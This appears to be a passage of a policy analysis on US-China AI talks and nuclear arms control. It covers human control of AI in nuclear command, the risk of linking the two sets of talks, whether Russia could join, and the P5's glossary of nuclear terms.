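Some experts would start with command and control, where AI and nuclear weapons overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations. Li Bin also sees a possible opening, because Chinese scholars worry that new technologies could cause an unintended nuclear conflict. Cai lists "red lines" for AI in nuclear command among the subjects for the AI dialogue.

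Others would keep the AI talks well away from arms control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices. China Daily reported that when someone at Brookings asked James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he replied, "The short answer is no," citing different views of the risks and a lack of data.

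In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua warns against rushing into substantive military talks and thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. He proposes instead that the two countries break nuclear decision-making into steps and identify the risks of using AI at each one, which they could do without revealing how many missiles either has.

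A formal link between the two sets of talks would put the AI incident channel at greater risk. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a dispute stops the nuclear talks and a 10% chance that a separate dispute stops the AI channel. Without a link, the AI channel has a 0.9³ = 73% chance of lasting three years. If either dispute stops both, that chance falls to (0.9 × 0.8)³ = 37%. A serious crisis over Taiwan might end both even without a link, but a routine arms sale could stop the nuclear talks and leave the AI channel open.

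The AI track could help more indirectly. A launch-notice arrangement would need the same kinds of staff, equipment and messages as the incident channel. If the channel works for a year or two, Chinese officials will have some evidence that they can exchange warnings with Washington without giving away secrets. They could then set up a separate line, run by the armed forces, for launch notices.

### How could Russia join the talks on AI?

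Extending the US-China AI Dialogue to Russia makes little sense for most of its agenda, since Washington and Beijing want to discuss the most capable AI models, and few of those come from Russia. American officials would also hesitate to discuss testing methods or network weaknesses with a government at war in Ukraine. Adding a third country would turn one relationship into three, any of which could disrupt the talks. Sun suggests a much narrower extension, in which China and the United States encourage Russia, Britain and France to join them in adopting the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Britain and France have already made that pledge, but Russia says only that human judgment plays a decisive role, so it would probably be the hardest to persuade.

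The three-way dialogue promised in Shenzhen is a better place to discuss false alarms and cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and its agreed subject already covers both. It would include all three countries whose forces matter most, and probably the officials responsible for those forces. But the dialogue has no date, and Russia has shown little urgency about starting it. Moscow may also use it to raise missile defence and British and French weapons, leaving little time for AI. Peczeli and colleagues summarise research finding that Russian policy documents have put less and less emphasis on arms control, while treating deterrence as the basis of stability. Russian officials may therefore care more about holding the meeting than about reaching any particular result.

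The P5 already exists, which is a great advantage. Its officials met in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association, though none of the five governments has described what they discussed. It includes Britain and France, as Russia wants, and the Chinese government calls it an important platform. But the P5 has achieved little in more than 15 years of meetings. These are infrequent and often involve only technical experts, so the P5 would be a bad place to handle an AI emergency.

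The five countries have produced two editions of their glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. A third edition would be slow work, but it could usefully define "human control" and "human in the loop", which governments use loosely. Each government would have to say, for example, whether an officer who has 30 seconds to reject a computer's recommendation is in control. Agreeing on an answer would require no inspections or cuts to arsenals.
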